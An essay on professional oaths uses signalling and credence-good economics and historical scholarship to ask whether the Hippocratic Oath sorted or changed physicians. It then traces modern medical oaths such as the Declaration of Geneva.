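# The Hippocratic Oath as a Signal, and Whether Professional Pledges Change Conduct

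## How an oath could sort people or change them

A professional oath is a solemn promise about future conduct that people make when they enter an occupation. The best known is the Hippocratic Oath, an ancient Greek text named after the physician Hippocrates, which many medical schools still adapt for their graduates. Some medieval craft guilds also had oaths. Lawyers and accountants in many countries take an oath before they may practise, and Dutch law has required all bank employees to take one since 2015. Engineers, programmers, scientists and AI researchers have written or proposed similar promises.

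Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026) note in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge* that physicians, financial professionals and public officials swear oaths in settings where nobody can fully specify good behaviour or constantly monitor it. The practice is somewhat puzzling, because an oath adds no monitoring and a dishonest person can swear one as easily as an honest person can.

An oath might still help by sorting people. If only committed or competent practitioners are willing or allowed to swear, then someone who picks a sworn practitioner does better than chance. An oath might also help by changing people, so that a doctor or banker behaves better after swearing than they otherwise would have. Either effect can occur without the other. Patients could use an oath to find good doctors even if swearing it changed no one's conduct, while an oath required of every doctor could improve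 them all without helping patients choose. For the Greek oath, sorting is only a hypothesis, because little evidence survives that ancient healers widely swore it.

An oath is a solemn personal promise made before witnesses or a god. A pledge is a public promise without that solemnity, and a code is a set of written rules, which may apply to people who never promised anything. The philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin, in *Pledging Integrity* (2016), examined occupational oaths as a way to manage ethics in business that could foster professionalism, prompt moral deliberation and strengthen compliance. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023), in *Why do oaths work?*, draw on de Bruin to suggest that such deliberation may be why breaking an oath is uncomfortable. A code can serve some of the same ends, but a company can issue one overnight, and it will cover employees who have never read it. An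 oath has to be spoken by each person, so whoever breaks it breaks their own word as well as a rule. An oath can also sort the members of a trade if they are free to decline it, which a code that covers everybody cannot do.

### Why clients cannot judge a healer or an adviser

A patient who recovers after taking a remedy may not know whether the remedy worked or the illness ran its course. Economists call such treatment a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973 for goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Financial advice is often a credence good too, because an investor can rarely tell whether a gain or loss came from the advice or from luck.

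George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars, describes what can happen when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. To apply this to healers, suppose that a good healer's care is worth 100 to patients, a bad healer's is worth 40, and both kinds are equally common. Patients who cannot tell them apart will pay the average, 70. If good healers need at least 80 to stay in the trade, they leave, and patients then pay 40 for the bad healers who remain. Good care is no longer sold, even though patients would pay 100 for it and good healers would provide it for 80. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as institutions that counter the problem.

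Arrow (1963) had made a similar argument about medicine a few years earlier. *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* tried to explain why doctors do not behave like other sellers, and forty years later Savedoff, of the World Health Organization, credited it with creating health economics. Arrow started from the fact that patients cannot test a treatment before receiving it. Experience doesn't help much either, because few people have the same severe illness often enough to learn from it. The physician also knows far more than the patient about what a treatment is likely to do, and both know this. Arrow added a qualification that matters for ancient medicine, which is that physicians may once have known little more than their patients, but the market works the same way as long as both sides believe the physician knows more.

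Patients cannot enforce a standard of care, so they want some assurance that the physician is using medical knowledge on their behalf. Arrow argued that the obligation to do so becomes part of what the physician sells, though the buyer cannot inspect it thoroughly. He used this to explain why physicians hardly advertised or competed openly on price, and why people expected their advice on further treatment to be free of self-interest. In his account, a physician who avoids appearing to seek profit signals an intention to act for the patient. An oath would fit among these practices, but that does not show that patients have reason to believe it.

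### When swearing would be informative

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when such a signal carries information. In Spence's numerical example, an employer can observe applicants' schooling but not their ability. Workers in one group produce 1 and workers in the other produce 2. A quantity *y* of schooling costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, where cost includes time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has at least *y*\* of schooling and 1 to everybody else. Less productive workers stay away if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and more productive workers enrol if 2 − *y*\*/2 is greater than 1. Both conditions hold for any *y*\* between 1 and 2, so an employer who expects schooling to identify the more productive workers is right, even though schooling doesn't raise anyone's output in the example.

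A signal of this sort separates people when only one type sends it. It pools them when everyone sends it or nobody does, and observers then learn nothing from it. Separation depends on the signal being harder for one type to send than for the other. If schooling took the same money and effort for both groups, both would make the same choice.

An oath can pass or fail the same test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that patients pay a sworn healer 30 more a year than an unsworn one. Keeping the oath means turning down some income, such as fees for useless treatments. A committed healer gives up only 10, since he would turn most of that income down anyway, while an uncommitted one gives up 50. If everyone who swears keeps the oath, the committed healer gains 20 by swearing and the uncommitted one loses 20, so only the committed swear.

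But an uncommitted healer can also swear the oath and then ignore it. Let *p* be the yearly chance of exposure, and let exposure bring a loss of 50 through lost patients, fines or disgrace.

| Choice | Committed healer | Uncommitted healer |
|---|---|---|
| Do not swear | 0 | 0 |
| Swear and keep the oath | 30 − 10 = 20 | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| Swear and break the oath | 30 − 50*p* | 30 − 50*p* |

An uncommitted healer gains by swearing falsely whenever 30 − 50*p* is above zero, which means the chance of exposure is below 60%. A 60% chance is very high for a credence good, because patients cannot recognise poor treatment when they get it. As long as the premium stays at 30, every uncommitted healer below that threshold swears, and the oath does not distinguish them from committed healers.

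The premium would probably fall. If half of all healers are committed and everybody swears, patients who realize this will pay a sworn healer only 15 extra, and at that price lying is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 30%. Between 30% and 60%, some uncommitted healers swear and others do not, so the oath keeps a little of its value. Below 20%, the expected penalty for a breach is less than 10, so even a committed healer, whose cost of compliance is low, would save money by breaking the oath, and only a reluctance to break one's word keeps anyone honest.

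Even if an oath costs committed healers less than uncommitted ones, it may not separate them. In Spence's example, schooling comes only in fixed amounts, and one unit is too little to distinguish able people while three are more than they would find worthwhile. An oath can likewise demand too little or too much. A promise to be a good person costs nobody anything. If a vow cost a committed healer 35 and an uncommitted one 90, neither would take it for a premium of 30.

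An oath can last even if it reveals nothing about the people who swear it. In one of Spence's pooling cases, everyone gets the schooling because employers assume that anyone without it is less productive. Employers learn nothing from the schooling, but a worker who skipped it would be worse off. The same could happen in a profession where people would distrust anyone who refused to swear.

Patients won't pay more for an oath they have never heard of. In a survey of 198 people in the Netherlands, Kingsuwankul and colleagues found that almost half either did not know of the bankers' oath or thought it unlikely that one existed. Spence restricted his model to people who enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for reliable signalling. A healer who has treated the same families for decades needs an oath less than a newcomer does.

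Even an oath that sorts people perfectly may do more harm than good. In Spence's example, if the two groups are equally large and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5. With signalling, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive earn 2 minus schooling costs of more than 0.5, so both groups end up worse off. Braham and Bolle (2006), in *A difficulty with oaths*, applied a signalling model to sworn statements of trustworthiness and found that an oath that separates the trustworthy from the rest can be socially inefficient and can cause a general loss of trust. A June 2002 order, issued after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, prompted the paper. According to its working-paper version, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required the chief executives and finance chiefs of the country's 947 biggest companies to swear that, to the best of their knowledge, their accounts were accurate.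 In the healers' case, trust could fall, for example, because an oath that marks out the trustworthy gives people reason to trust unsworn healers less than before.

### Commitment and competence

Patients want a healer who will not exploit them and who knows what to do. The invented oath above bears only on the first wish. It separates healers by how much they mind giving up dishonest income, which can reveal commitment but not skill, since a clumsy healer may mind no more than a skilled one. Spence noted that the cost of a signal can correlate with one kind of ability and not with another, so the same signal is informative for some jobs and useless for others.

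Swearing an oath could reveal competence if it followed something that unskilled people find hard, such as an examination, or a long apprenticeship if able pupils finish it with less effort. It could also reveal competence if established practitioners decided who was admitted, because they can judge a candidate's skill in a way that patients cannot. In each case the training, the examination or the practitioners' judgement separates the skilled from the unskilled, and the oath makes the result visible. Without any of these, the oath would not indicate skill, except to the extent that committed people also study harder.

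In Arrow's discussion of licensing, a state can exclude unqualified people from practice, certify qualified ones and let patients decide, or do neither. If every licensed doctor must also swear an oath, a patient who knows that a doctor is licensed learns nothing more from the oath. Entry requirements guarantee training, but they do not guarantee that a doctor will keep performing well as medical technology changes, a point Arrow credited to the economist Reuben Kessel.

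### How selection imitates an effect

Sorting helps patients, but it makes it harder for researchers to tell whether an oath changes conduct. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members. Half are careful, and 2% of them commit some misconduct in a year. The other half are careless, and 10% of them do. The profession offers a voluntary oath, and 400 of the careful members and 100 of the careless ones swear it. Assume the oath doesn't change anyone's conduct.

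Among the 500 who swore, 8 careful and 10 careless members offend, a rate of 3.6%. Among the 500 who did not, 2 careful and 40 careless members offend, a rate of 8.4%. Swearers offend less than half as often, yet the profession has the same 60 offenders it had before the oath. The gap is a selection effect, a difference that existed before anyone swore. A treatment effect, a change caused by the oath itself, would have reduced the total below 60.

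Making the oath compulsory is one way to tell sorting from change. If all 1,000 members must swear, a fall in the overall misconduct rate from 6% cannot come from who chose to swear. It could still come from something else that year, such as a new law or a scandal. Researchers therefore compare the change over time with that in a similar group that did not have to swear, a method called difference-in-differences. If misconduct falls from 6% to 4% among those who must swear and from 6% to 5% in the comparison group, they attribute one percentage point of the fall to the oath. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Integrity Pledges Improve Financial Reporting?* (2023) describes a study that used this method to compare firms whose finance chief had to pledge integrity with firms whose finance chief did not. The method relies on the two kinds of firm being otherwise much alike. It also misses people who leave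 a profession, or never enter it, to avoid the oath.

A compulsory oath may also be less effective than a voluntary one. In a laboratory experiment, Kingsuwankul (2025), *Are mandatory oaths effective in groups?*, found that an oath reduced lying more when people could choose whether to swear it, and attributed this to a stronger inner motivation to keep it. If the same is true in the professions, studies of compulsory oaths will tend to understate how much a voluntary oath affects those who take it.

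A randomised offer still lets members choose whether to swear. Researchers could draw 500 members of the same profession by lot and invite only them to take the oath. If the draw yields 250 careful and 250 careless members, and they respond as before, 200 of the careful and 50 of the careless accept. Without the oath, the invited group would have had 30 offenders, 9 of them among the 250 swearers. If the oath halves misconduct among those who take it, the swearers' 9 become 4.5, and the expected total for the invited group falls to 25.5, or 5.1%. Members who were not invited still offend at 6%. The difference is 0.9 points across the invited group. Since only half of that group swore, this amounts to 1.8 points per swearer, half of the 3.6% rate at which they would otherwise have offended. It is crucial to compare everyone who was invited, including those who refused, with everyone who was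 not, because comparing swearers with refusers would bring back the selection effect.

Hicken, Leider and colleagues ran a field experiment of this type in the Philippines, where they invited randomly chosen voters to promise not to sell their votes. Most accepted, and the invitation reduced vote-selling, with a larger effect in races where the payments were smaller. In all such designs, the invitation itself may make people think about the issue, including those who decline, in which case some of the measured effect is not due to the promise.

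### Ways an oath could change conduct

If an oath does alter behaviour, it can do so through several channels, which leave different traces.

The simplest way an oath could change conduct is by reminding people what their profession expects, which they may know well but not be thinking about when they make a decision. A poster on the wall might do this nearly as well. The effect should be strongest just after swearing and then fade, so a single ceremony at graduation would do little to influence a doctor twenty years later.

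An oath can work through self-image even when no one is watching. Someone who has sworn and then cheats must think of themselves as an oath-breaker, which may be harder to bear than having told a lie. Kingsuwankul and colleagues describe a fixed moral burden for breaking the oath at all, plus a further one for lies that could be definitively exposed. In their experiment, the share of advisers who always told the truth was 9.2% without an oath and 39.7% with one that their investors didn't know about. The distress of breaking an oath also makes it harder to fake, so it helps sort people as well as change them. If breaking a sworn promise causes the uncommitted healer of the earlier example distress worth 20, false swearing is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below 20%, instead of 60%. If the distress is worth 30 or more, false swearing isn't worthwhile at any chance of exposure.

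An oath can affect a person's reputation only if other people know it exists. In a version of the same experiment where investors knew of the oath, 74.0% of advisers were always truthful. A banker whose clients have never heard of the bankers' oath risks little damage to their reputation with those clients by breaking it, though colleagues may still know of it.

An oath may also work through group identity. New members who swear together, in the same words as their predecessors, may come to see certain conduct as unworthy of people like them. If so, the ceremony would serve a purpose that signing a form does not. But loyalty to the profession could also harm the public if it makes members reluctant to report one another. Evidence on wording is limited, but Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* reports an experiment in which specific promises did best and oaths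 that stressed social bonds or self-image had no significant effect. This does not show that self-image is unimportant, since a plain promise may engage it just as well.

Finally, an oath can supply grounds for punishment. In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, offenders weigh gains against expected penalties. CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that, on this view, a promise that creates no new duties or legal penalties should change nothing. The objection loses its force where breaking the oath can bring a professional before a disciplinary board, but any change in conduct may then come from the threat of discipline rather than the swearing. Lawmakers could give the same board power over a code that nobody has sworn, and only a comparison between the two arrangements would show what swearing adds.

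## The ancient Greek oath

In Greece around 400 BC, anyone who claimed to heal could call himself an *iatros*, the ordinary word for a physician, because no city issued licences. Aristotle remarked that people used the word for ordinary practitioners, masters of the art and men who had studied some medicine as part of their education (quoted in Yulia Ustinova, *Scripta Classica Israelica*, 2024). Physicians competed with drug sellers, miracle workers and quacks, and many travelled from city to city looking for work.

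The *Law* is a short treatise in the Hippocratic Corpus, the Greek medical writings that later readers attributed to Hippocrates. Ustinova dates it to the late fifth or early fourth century BC. It complains that bad physicians face no punishment "except disgrace, and that does not hurt those who are familiar with it" (translation from Harvard Classics' *Oath and Law of Hippocrates*, 1910). It compares these physicians to the extras in a tragedy, who have the dress and bearing of actors but are not actors.

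He overstated his case. Ustinova points to a fifth-century law from the city of Teos, under which anyone who used harmful drugs faced death along with his family. Candidates for city physician also had to show their credentials. But the law at Teos dealt with poisoning, not incompetence, and few physicians ever held a city post. In *Healing Heroes*, a commentary on the Greek text of the oath, Martin (2020) writes that the Greeks considered a patient's death from mishandled treatment neither illegal nor unjust.

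Patients had to judge physicians by what they could see. *The Ancient Physician* (Horstmanshoff, 1990) used this to explain why Hippocratic writers put so much effort into prognosis. In the case histories known as the *Epidemics*, about 60% of the patients die, and the physicians who recorded the cases did not hide this. A physician who had predicted a death could disclaim responsibility for it, and one who told patients about symptoms they had not mentioned won their trust. City assemblies appointed the public physicians, and Horstmanshoff thinks a stirring speech impressed them more than technique did.

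### What the swearer gave up

The oath is about twenty lines long in Greek. The swearer calls as witnesses Apollo the Physician, the healing god Asclepius, Health, All-heal and all the other gods and goddesses. Martin (2019) argues in *Healing Heroes*, the first part of the same commentary, that the Greek word for witnesses here is closer to "judges", who would also decide the punishment for breaking the oath. The swearer also binds himself to a written contract, whose terms probably varied with each pupil's means.

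The physician taking the oath promises to treat his teacher as a parent, share his livelihood with him, support him if he falls into need, and teach his sons for free. These promises could cost him more than the rest of the oath combined, but the cost doesn't depend on how he treats patients. If anything, it would be higher for a physician who expected to prosper, because he would have more to share, so it would not screen out the incompetent. It might deter someone who wanted a few months' training before setting up elsewhere. A teacher would also notice if his former pupil stopped supporting him, and could perhaps have taken the contract to court.

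The swearer promises to teach medicine to his own sons, his teacher's sons, and pupils who have signed a contract and sworn an oath, and to nobody else. He gives up the fees that other pupils would have paid. This promise has some bearing on competence, since it implies that each sworn physician learned from another. According to the *Law*, good training required natural talent, early tuition, a suitable place, hard work and time. But pupils from outside the family had to swear before the teaching began, so their oath could not certify skill, and a physician's son qualified for training by birth.

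Ustinova suggests there were two ceremonies, one when a boy began his studies and another when he became a physician, and that the oath probably belonged to the second. A ceremony at the end of training could have certified skill if older physicians turned weak candidates away. Her evidence that they did is slight. Aristotle wrote that physicians should answer to other physicians, and she thinks he may have had a real practice in mind.

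The swearer next promises to use diet and regimen to help the sick and to keep them from harm, "according to my ability and judgment". A fraud can promise this as easily as anyone else, because the physician decides what his own judgment requires.

The swearer promises not to give a deadly drug to anyone who asks for one, or to suggest it. In theory, this creates the difference in cost that a signal needs, because a man who would sell poison gives up a trade that may have paid well, while one who would never sell it loses nothing. But the clause is aimed at potential accomplices to murder, and there is little reason to expect such people to refuse to swear falsely. Martin cites Tacitus's story that the physician Xenophon helped to kill the emperor Claudius with a poisoned feather. Xenophon came from Cos, Hippocrates' island, and belonged to the Asclepiads, the family that claimed descent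 from Asclepius. We don't know whether he had sworn the oath.

The promise not to give a woman an abortive pessary is harder to classify. In other Hippocratic treatises, physicians recommend drugs to expel a dead or abnormal fetus, and in one the author advises a healthy girl on ending a pregnancy. Plato and Aristotle both accepted abortion in some circumstances. A kind and capable physician might therefore have refused to swear this clause, so it would separate people by moral or religious conviction more than by care for patients. Martin suggests that the swearer may have been renouncing a dangerous method and not abortion as such, because these pessaries could cause severe inflammation and sterility. That would make the clause a matter of safe practice, although Soranus, a physician who wrote around AD 100, quoted it as a ban on all abortive drugs.

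The swearer also promises not to cut patients who suffer from bladder stones, and to leave this to men who do such work. The promise deprives an overconfident physician of fees, but not a cautious one who would have sent these patients elsewhere anyway. An operation is also hard to hide. Of the promises about conduct, this one bears most clearly on competence, because the swearer admits a limit to his skill. But the text is uncertain. Some scholars translate it as a ban on all surgery, "not even" excepting the stone. Such a ban would be odd around 400 BC, when Greek physicians advertised surgery as part of their art. Martin reports Steven Miles's suggestion that somebody inserted the passage in Roman or early Christian times.

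The swearer promises to avoid all wrongdoing in patients' houses, particularly sexual acts with women or men, free or enslaved. He also promises to keep silent about anything he sees or hears, even outside his work, that ought not to be repeated. A decent man would give up little by keeping these promises, but an opportunist would give up a good deal. The promises don't cover skill, but a household was more likely to notice a seduction or a leaked secret than a poor choice of treatment. According to Martin, no law prevented a visiting physician from having consensual relations with a member of the household, so the swearer was promising more than the law required.

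At the end, the swearer asks that if he keeps the oath, he may enjoy his life and his art, honoured by all men for all time, and that if he breaks it, he may suffer the opposite. Heinrich von Staden, a historian of ancient medicine whom Martin quotes, saw the motive here as "external human approbation and its benefits, not internalized moral beacons". The swearer stakes his good name but mentions no one who could take it away. Apart from whatever a teacher could claim under the contract, he leaves enforcement to the gods.

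### The case for reading it as a signal

The idea that the oath was a signal is modern and comes from models that economists devised for other institutions. It would fit the situation of a physician who arrives in a city where nobody knows him. He cannot prove his skill, and no court will punish him for poor treatment. But he has renounced poison, seduction and gossip, the things a household has most reason to fear from a stranger in the sickroom. An honest man gives up less by renouncing them than a dishonest one does, and the physician has also invited the gods to ruin him if he lies.

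The economist Peter Leeson showed in 2012 how a divine penalty could serve the same purpose as a court. He studied medieval trials by ordeal, in which an accused person might have to carry a hot iron or reach into boiling water, and God would supposedly protect the innocent. A guilty believer confesses or settles because he expects to be burned and convicted, while an innocent one agrees to the ordeal because he expects a miracle. Their choices therefore reveal who is guilty before the ordeal begins. Leeson argued that priests understood this and arranged the ordeals so that most people who went through with them passed.

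A divine penalty deters only people who believe in it. In the previous section's invented example, an uncommitted healer with a 10% chance of exposure expects to gain 25 a year by swearing falsely. Suppose he also thinks the gods might ruin him for it, a loss of 500. He won't swear if he puts the chance of this above 5%, so even a weak belief is enough to deter him. A complete sceptic will still swear, because he still expects to gain 25.

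The oath's value to patients then depends on how many uncommitted healers are sceptics. If half of 100 healers are committed and 80% of the rest fear the gods, only 10 swear falsely, and 50 of the 60 sworn healers, or 83%, are committed. If only 20% of the rest fear the gods, 40 swear falsely, and the committed make up 56% of the sworn, barely above their 50% share of all healers. Strict promises may also deter devout physicians who worry about breaking the oath by accident, a worry sceptics would not share. The phrase about "ability and judgment" would have eased that worry somewhat.

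Laurence Iannaccone's work on religious groups suggests a reason for the oath's odder demands. In a 1992 paper, he asked why some sects and communes impose burdensome rules on dress, diet or sex. Such rules drive away people who want the benefits of membership without contributing. They also make life outside the group less attractive, so those who stay put more into it. Sworn physicians would have had a similar problem, because one poisoner or seducer could damage the reputation they all shared. Promises to support an ageing teacher and live in purity might have kept out half-hearted recruits, provided that members could observe one another and expel offenders.

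Ustinova comes close to this view without using the economics. She argues that by the late fifth century BC, Hippocratic physicians formed a brotherhood with secret knowledge and initiation rites. The public could not tell a competent doctor from a fraud, but initiated physicians could recognise one another and may have carried signs of their initiation, which she likens to a "modern-day diploma hanging on the wall". Her evidence includes a phrase in the Hippocratic text *Precepts* that she translates as "physician who has been made a brother". Other editors take it to mean someone who treats patients in a brotherly manner, and estimates of the text's date span about five centuries.

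The oath was probably not visible to patients in the way a diploma on a wall is. In a trial by ordeal, the court watched the accused decide whether to undergo it, but a physician's patients in a new city had not watched him swear. He had to tell them he had sworn, and an unsworn healer could make the same claim. Patients were least able to check the oaths of travelling physicians, who most needed a signal.

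### Who wrote the oath, and for whom

Hippocrates probably did not write the oath. The Harvard Classics still counted it among five or six of his genuine works in 1910. According to *Hippocrates Now* (King, 2020), scholars now attribute none of the Hippocratic Corpus to him. Horstmanshoff adds that no evidence from the fourth century BC shows physicians treating Hippocrates as an authority, so his name would not necessarily have impressed patients at the time.

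Ludwig Edelstein's 1943 theory of the oath's authorship fits Iannaccone's model best. Edelstein argued that only Pythagoreans could have written the oath. These followers of the philosopher Pythagoras lived in close communities in southern Italy, with strict rules about diet and purity. They revered their teacher as a father and shared property, and Edelstein thought that they alone among the Greeks rejected suicide and abortion. Such a sect might well have used demanding promises to keep its members committed. But a patient who knew that a physician had sworn the oath would have learned mainly about the physician's creed.

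Few scholars now accept all of Edelstein's theory. Tolsa (2019) reports in *On the Origins of the Hippocratic Oath* that scholars have largely dismissed it for lack of evidence, and that a series of studies has instead connected the oath with mainstream Greek ethics. Ustinova lists several historians who agree with Edelstein to some degree. She accepts that there was Pythagorean influence on the oath but denies that it is a Pythagorean document.

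Jacques Jouanna, who published an edition of the text in 2018, explains the oath by a change in medical teaching. The Asclepiads of Cos and neighbouring Cnidus had taught medicine within the family. Once they began to admit outsiders, they needed a way to bind these pupils to them. An ancient commentary attributed to the physician Galen, which survives in Arabic fragments, tells a similar story, in which Hippocrates fears that the craft will die out. Tolsa objects that the surviving Greek training contracts show no such close ties between teacher and pupil, although the existence of these contracts suggests that the arrangement in the oath had some basis in practice.

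If Jouanna is right, the oath was addressed chiefly to teachers. A physician who took in a stranger's son could not know whether the boy would support him in old age or sell the craft to others. Like a patient choosing a healer, he had to judge whether he could trust someone he didn't know. An oath backed by a contract might have helped him identify trustworthy pupils, even if it didn't help patients identify trustworthy healers.

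### Whether the promises to patients came later

Most scholars date the oath to the late fifth or early fourth century BC. Von Staden compared its wording with other Greek oaths and the rest of the Corpus, and found many expressions more typical of later Greek. For instance, the swearer invokes several gods by name and then all the others, and the first certain example of this pattern dates from 310 BC. The phrase for sexual acts appears elsewhere only in post-classical texts. Von Staden called for scholars to re-examine the date, but he did not propose a new one. Jouanna replied that unusual words prove little in such an unusual text, and that written contracts backed by oaths were already in use in classical times.

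Tolsa goes further, arguing that the duties to the teacher and the limits on teaching came first, and that somebody added the promises about patients between the mid-second century BC and the mid-first century AD. He starts with the Roman statesman Cato the Elder, who warned his son around 160 BC that Greek physicians "have sworn between them to kill all barbarians with their medicine", and that they charged fees so that their victims would trust them.

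Cato said he was reporting what he had learned in Athens, and Tolsa thinks he had been reading there. The accusation would be strange if he had read the whole oath, which includes promises to harm nobody. It makes more sense if he had seen only a pledge of loyalty among physicians and a fictitious speech called the *Embassy*, in which barbarian kings ask Hippocrates for help against a plague. He gets information about the disease from them, pretends he cannot come, and hurries off to help the Greeks.

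Tolsa also compares the oath with an inscription of the second or first century BC from Philadelphia, in present-day western Turkey. Members of a private cult there swore to avoid deceit, poison, abortive drugs and illicit sex with free people or slaves, in the same order as in the oath. The addition would have come at a time when Romans were anxious about Greek doctors in their homes. Tolsa suggests that a historian of Cos made up the older part in the third century BC to explain how medicine had spread beyond the Asclepiads. If so, that part may have begun as a scene in a book, and perhaps nobody had ever sworn it.

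The argument is ingenious, but much of it depends on Cato, who hated Greek physicians and may have twisted whatever he knew. Jouanna does not count the passage as evidence for the oath. The ancient biographer Plutarch thought that Cato was thinking of a well-known story in which Hippocrates refuses to treat the king of Persia. The oath may also have influenced the cult, rather than the reverse, as Charles Singer believed when he pointed out the resemblance to the inscription in 1951. Tolsa replies that nothing else in the cult has a clear connection with medicine. He concedes that the history of the Hippocratic texts before the first century AD "remains a black box".

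Tolsa's theory bears on whether the oath was a signal, because the promises he thinks were added later are the ones patients would have cared about. If he is right, no physician of Hippocrates' time used this oath to renounce poison or seduction. But a later editor who added those promises to calm nervous Romans would have meant them to work roughly as a signal. There is little sign that they did. In the first century AD, Pliny the Elder, the kind of reader they should have reassured, accused Greek physicians of poisoning people, scheming over wills and committing adultery in great houses. Tolsa notes that Pliny seems not to have known of the promises.

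### How many swore, and who knew

Ancient references to the oath are few. In a comedy by Aristophanes from 411 BC, one character proposes swearing by the community of Hippocrates, and another swears by all the gods together. Some scholars take this as a joke about the oath, but Hippocrates was a common name, and the line may be about someone else. The first certain references come more than four centuries later, from Scribonius Largus, physician to the emperor Claudius, and then from Soranus. Both knew the clause on abortion. By the second century AD, some doctors thought a medical education should begin with the oath. This shows that students read it, though they may not have sworn it.

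Plato, a contemporary of Hippocrates, mentions him in the *Protagoras*. Socrates gives studying medicine with Hippocrates as an everyday example of paying to learn a profession, alongside studying sculpture with Polyclitus or Phidias. The fee is compatible with the oath, which promises free lessons only to the teacher's family. Socrates does not mention an oath, though he had no need to in a passing example. Still, if Hippocrates had been known for making pupils from outside his family swear to treat him as a father, a sculptor's paying pupil would be an odd comparison. The passage is therefore some evidence against a famous oath, but weaker evidence against an obscure one.

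Scholars disagree widely about how many physicians swore the oath. The historian Vivian Nutton once suggested that physicians may not have generally sworn it until the sixteenth century, though he later accepted that people in antiquity widely saw it as a summary of ethical practice. Ustinova grants that not every Hippocratic physician took it but doubts that those who did were a tiny minority. Horstmanshoff thinks that only a minority subscribed to its ethics, and that they did so partly because they feared losing their reputation.

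The oath could still have worked as a signal if few people swore it, as long as patients knew who had. The lack of public knowledge is a more serious problem for the signalling reading. Tolsa finds the oath mentioned only by medical authors and in medical texts, and suggests that few people outside medicine knew of it. The best evidence that the public did know of it is an Athenian inscription of the second century AD, which Ustinova cites. It honours a physician of blameless morals and says that looking at or touching patients improperly is contrary to "statute and oath". If this is the Hippocratic oath, some of the public had heard of it by then, but that was more than five hundred years after Hippocrates.

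### A guild or a signal

Harvard Classics treats the oath as proof that physicians in Hippocrates' day already had a guild, with rules for training and a professional ideal. Ted Levy, a retired doctor, gives a less flattering account in a December 2022 post on Econlib, arguing that much of the oath served to limit competition and raise physicians' incomes. Under its terms, new members support their teachers financially. Teachers' sons get free training without having to show any ability, while most other people cannot be trained at all. Levy reads even the clause against cutting for stone as an agreement between physicians and surgeons to stay out of each other's business.

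The clauses about teaching fit this reading better than they fit a signal to patients, who gain nothing when a physician supports his old teacher. But Levy's two guilds, one for doctors and one for barber-surgeons, resemble medieval Europe more than Greece, where physicians also operated. The wording is also unusual for an organised body. The oath opens with "I swear", and Martin cites the classicist Alan Sommerstein, who found that oaths administered by cities or religious societies hardly ever do. The oath may not even ban teaching outsiders, because in von Staden's translation "no other" refers to the convention by which pupils swear, not to the people a physician may teach.

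A bigger difficulty for the guild reading is that anyone in a Greek city could practise medicine without swearing an oath. Medieval guilds could often stop outsiders from working, but sworn Greek physicians could at most refuse to train them. That would have raised fees only if patients thought Hippocratic training was worth paying for, so the guild reading depends partly on the signalling reading. In a comment on Levy's post, the economist Pierre Lemieux recalled that Jouanna and Edelstein had given him the impression of a brand name in a free market. A brand can fit both readings, since its owners may limit who uses it partly to protect quality and partly to keep the price up.

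Records of expulsions would help to tell the two readings apart. Physicians who cared about their standing with patients would have expelled seducers and poisoners, while those who mainly wanted to protect their incomes would have expelled colleagues who taught outsiders or cut their fees. Admission records would help too. If teachers turned away their own untalented sons and accepted gifted strangers, patients had reason to value the training. Prices could also be strong evidence. A premium that came only from scarcity should have shrunk as the number of sworn physicians grew, but patients who were paying for trust would have kept paying it as long as the oath kept its reputation.

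The closest surviving evidence of what patients valued in city physicians comes from decrees that towns carved in stone to honour them. Horstmanshoff translates one of about 70 BC from the Greek town of Gytheion, which honours a Spartan physician named Damiadas. The townspeople praised his skill and conduct over two years, his equal treatment of rich and poor, slave and free, and his offer to work without pay when the town was short of money. They gave him the right to own land and a house there. The surviving text does not mention an oath.

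## Medical oaths today

Perhaps only a minority of ancient physicians swore the Hippocratic Oath, but almost every new doctor in North America now swears some descendant of it. Gamble, Holler and colleagues (2019) describe its slow spread in *Is the Writing on the Wall for Current Medical Oaths?* By the tenth century there was a Christian version that invoked the Trinity instead of the Greek gods. The earliest record of a medical school requiring an oath dates from the Renaissance, and for several centuries only scattered schools required one. Edinburgh students recited a paraphrase in the 1700s, and Montpellier students swore a modified version in the early 1800s. In America the oath was briefly fashionable in the mid-eighteenth century, then declined.

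In 1928 Eben Carey asked 79 medical schools in the United States and Canada whether they had an oath. Only 14 of the 74 that replied used one. The practice spread quickly after the Second World War. *The uses of medical oaths in the twenty-first century* (Crawshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2016) reports that the share of responding schools using an oath was 72% in 1959, 96% in 1989 and 100% in both 1999 and 2009. Many schools now have students swear more than once. *The Use and Relevance of the Hippocratic Oath in 2015* (Dossabhoy, Feng and Desai, 2018) found this at 59 of the 67 US schools that replied, which were just under half of those contacted. Students usually swear at graduation and at the white coat ceremony, where they receive the short coats they will wear on hospital wards.

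The best-known modern text also came out of the war. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Geneva in 1948, a year after a court at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors of medical crimes. New physicians promised to put the health and life of the patient first and, even under threat, not to use their knowledge "contrary to the laws of humanity". The declaration replaced the Greek oath's contract between swearer and teacher with a promise of respect and gratitude, and physicians now pledged on their honour without calling on any god. The association calls the text a pledge, but graduates who recite it at a ceremony are in effect swearing an oath. A 2017 revision added respect for patients' autonomy and a promise that physicians would look after their own health.

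In 1964 the American physician Louis Lasagna wrote another version of the oath. Green (2017), in *Use of the Hippocratic or other professional oaths in UK medical schools*, notes that Lasagna took out the gods, the prohibitions on surgery and abortion, and the passages on fees and teachers. He replaced them with promises not to be ashamed to say "I know not" and to call in a colleague when a patient needs someone else's skills. Like the Greek clause on bladder stones, these promises acknowledge that a doctor's skill is limited, but they let each doctor decide where the limit lies.

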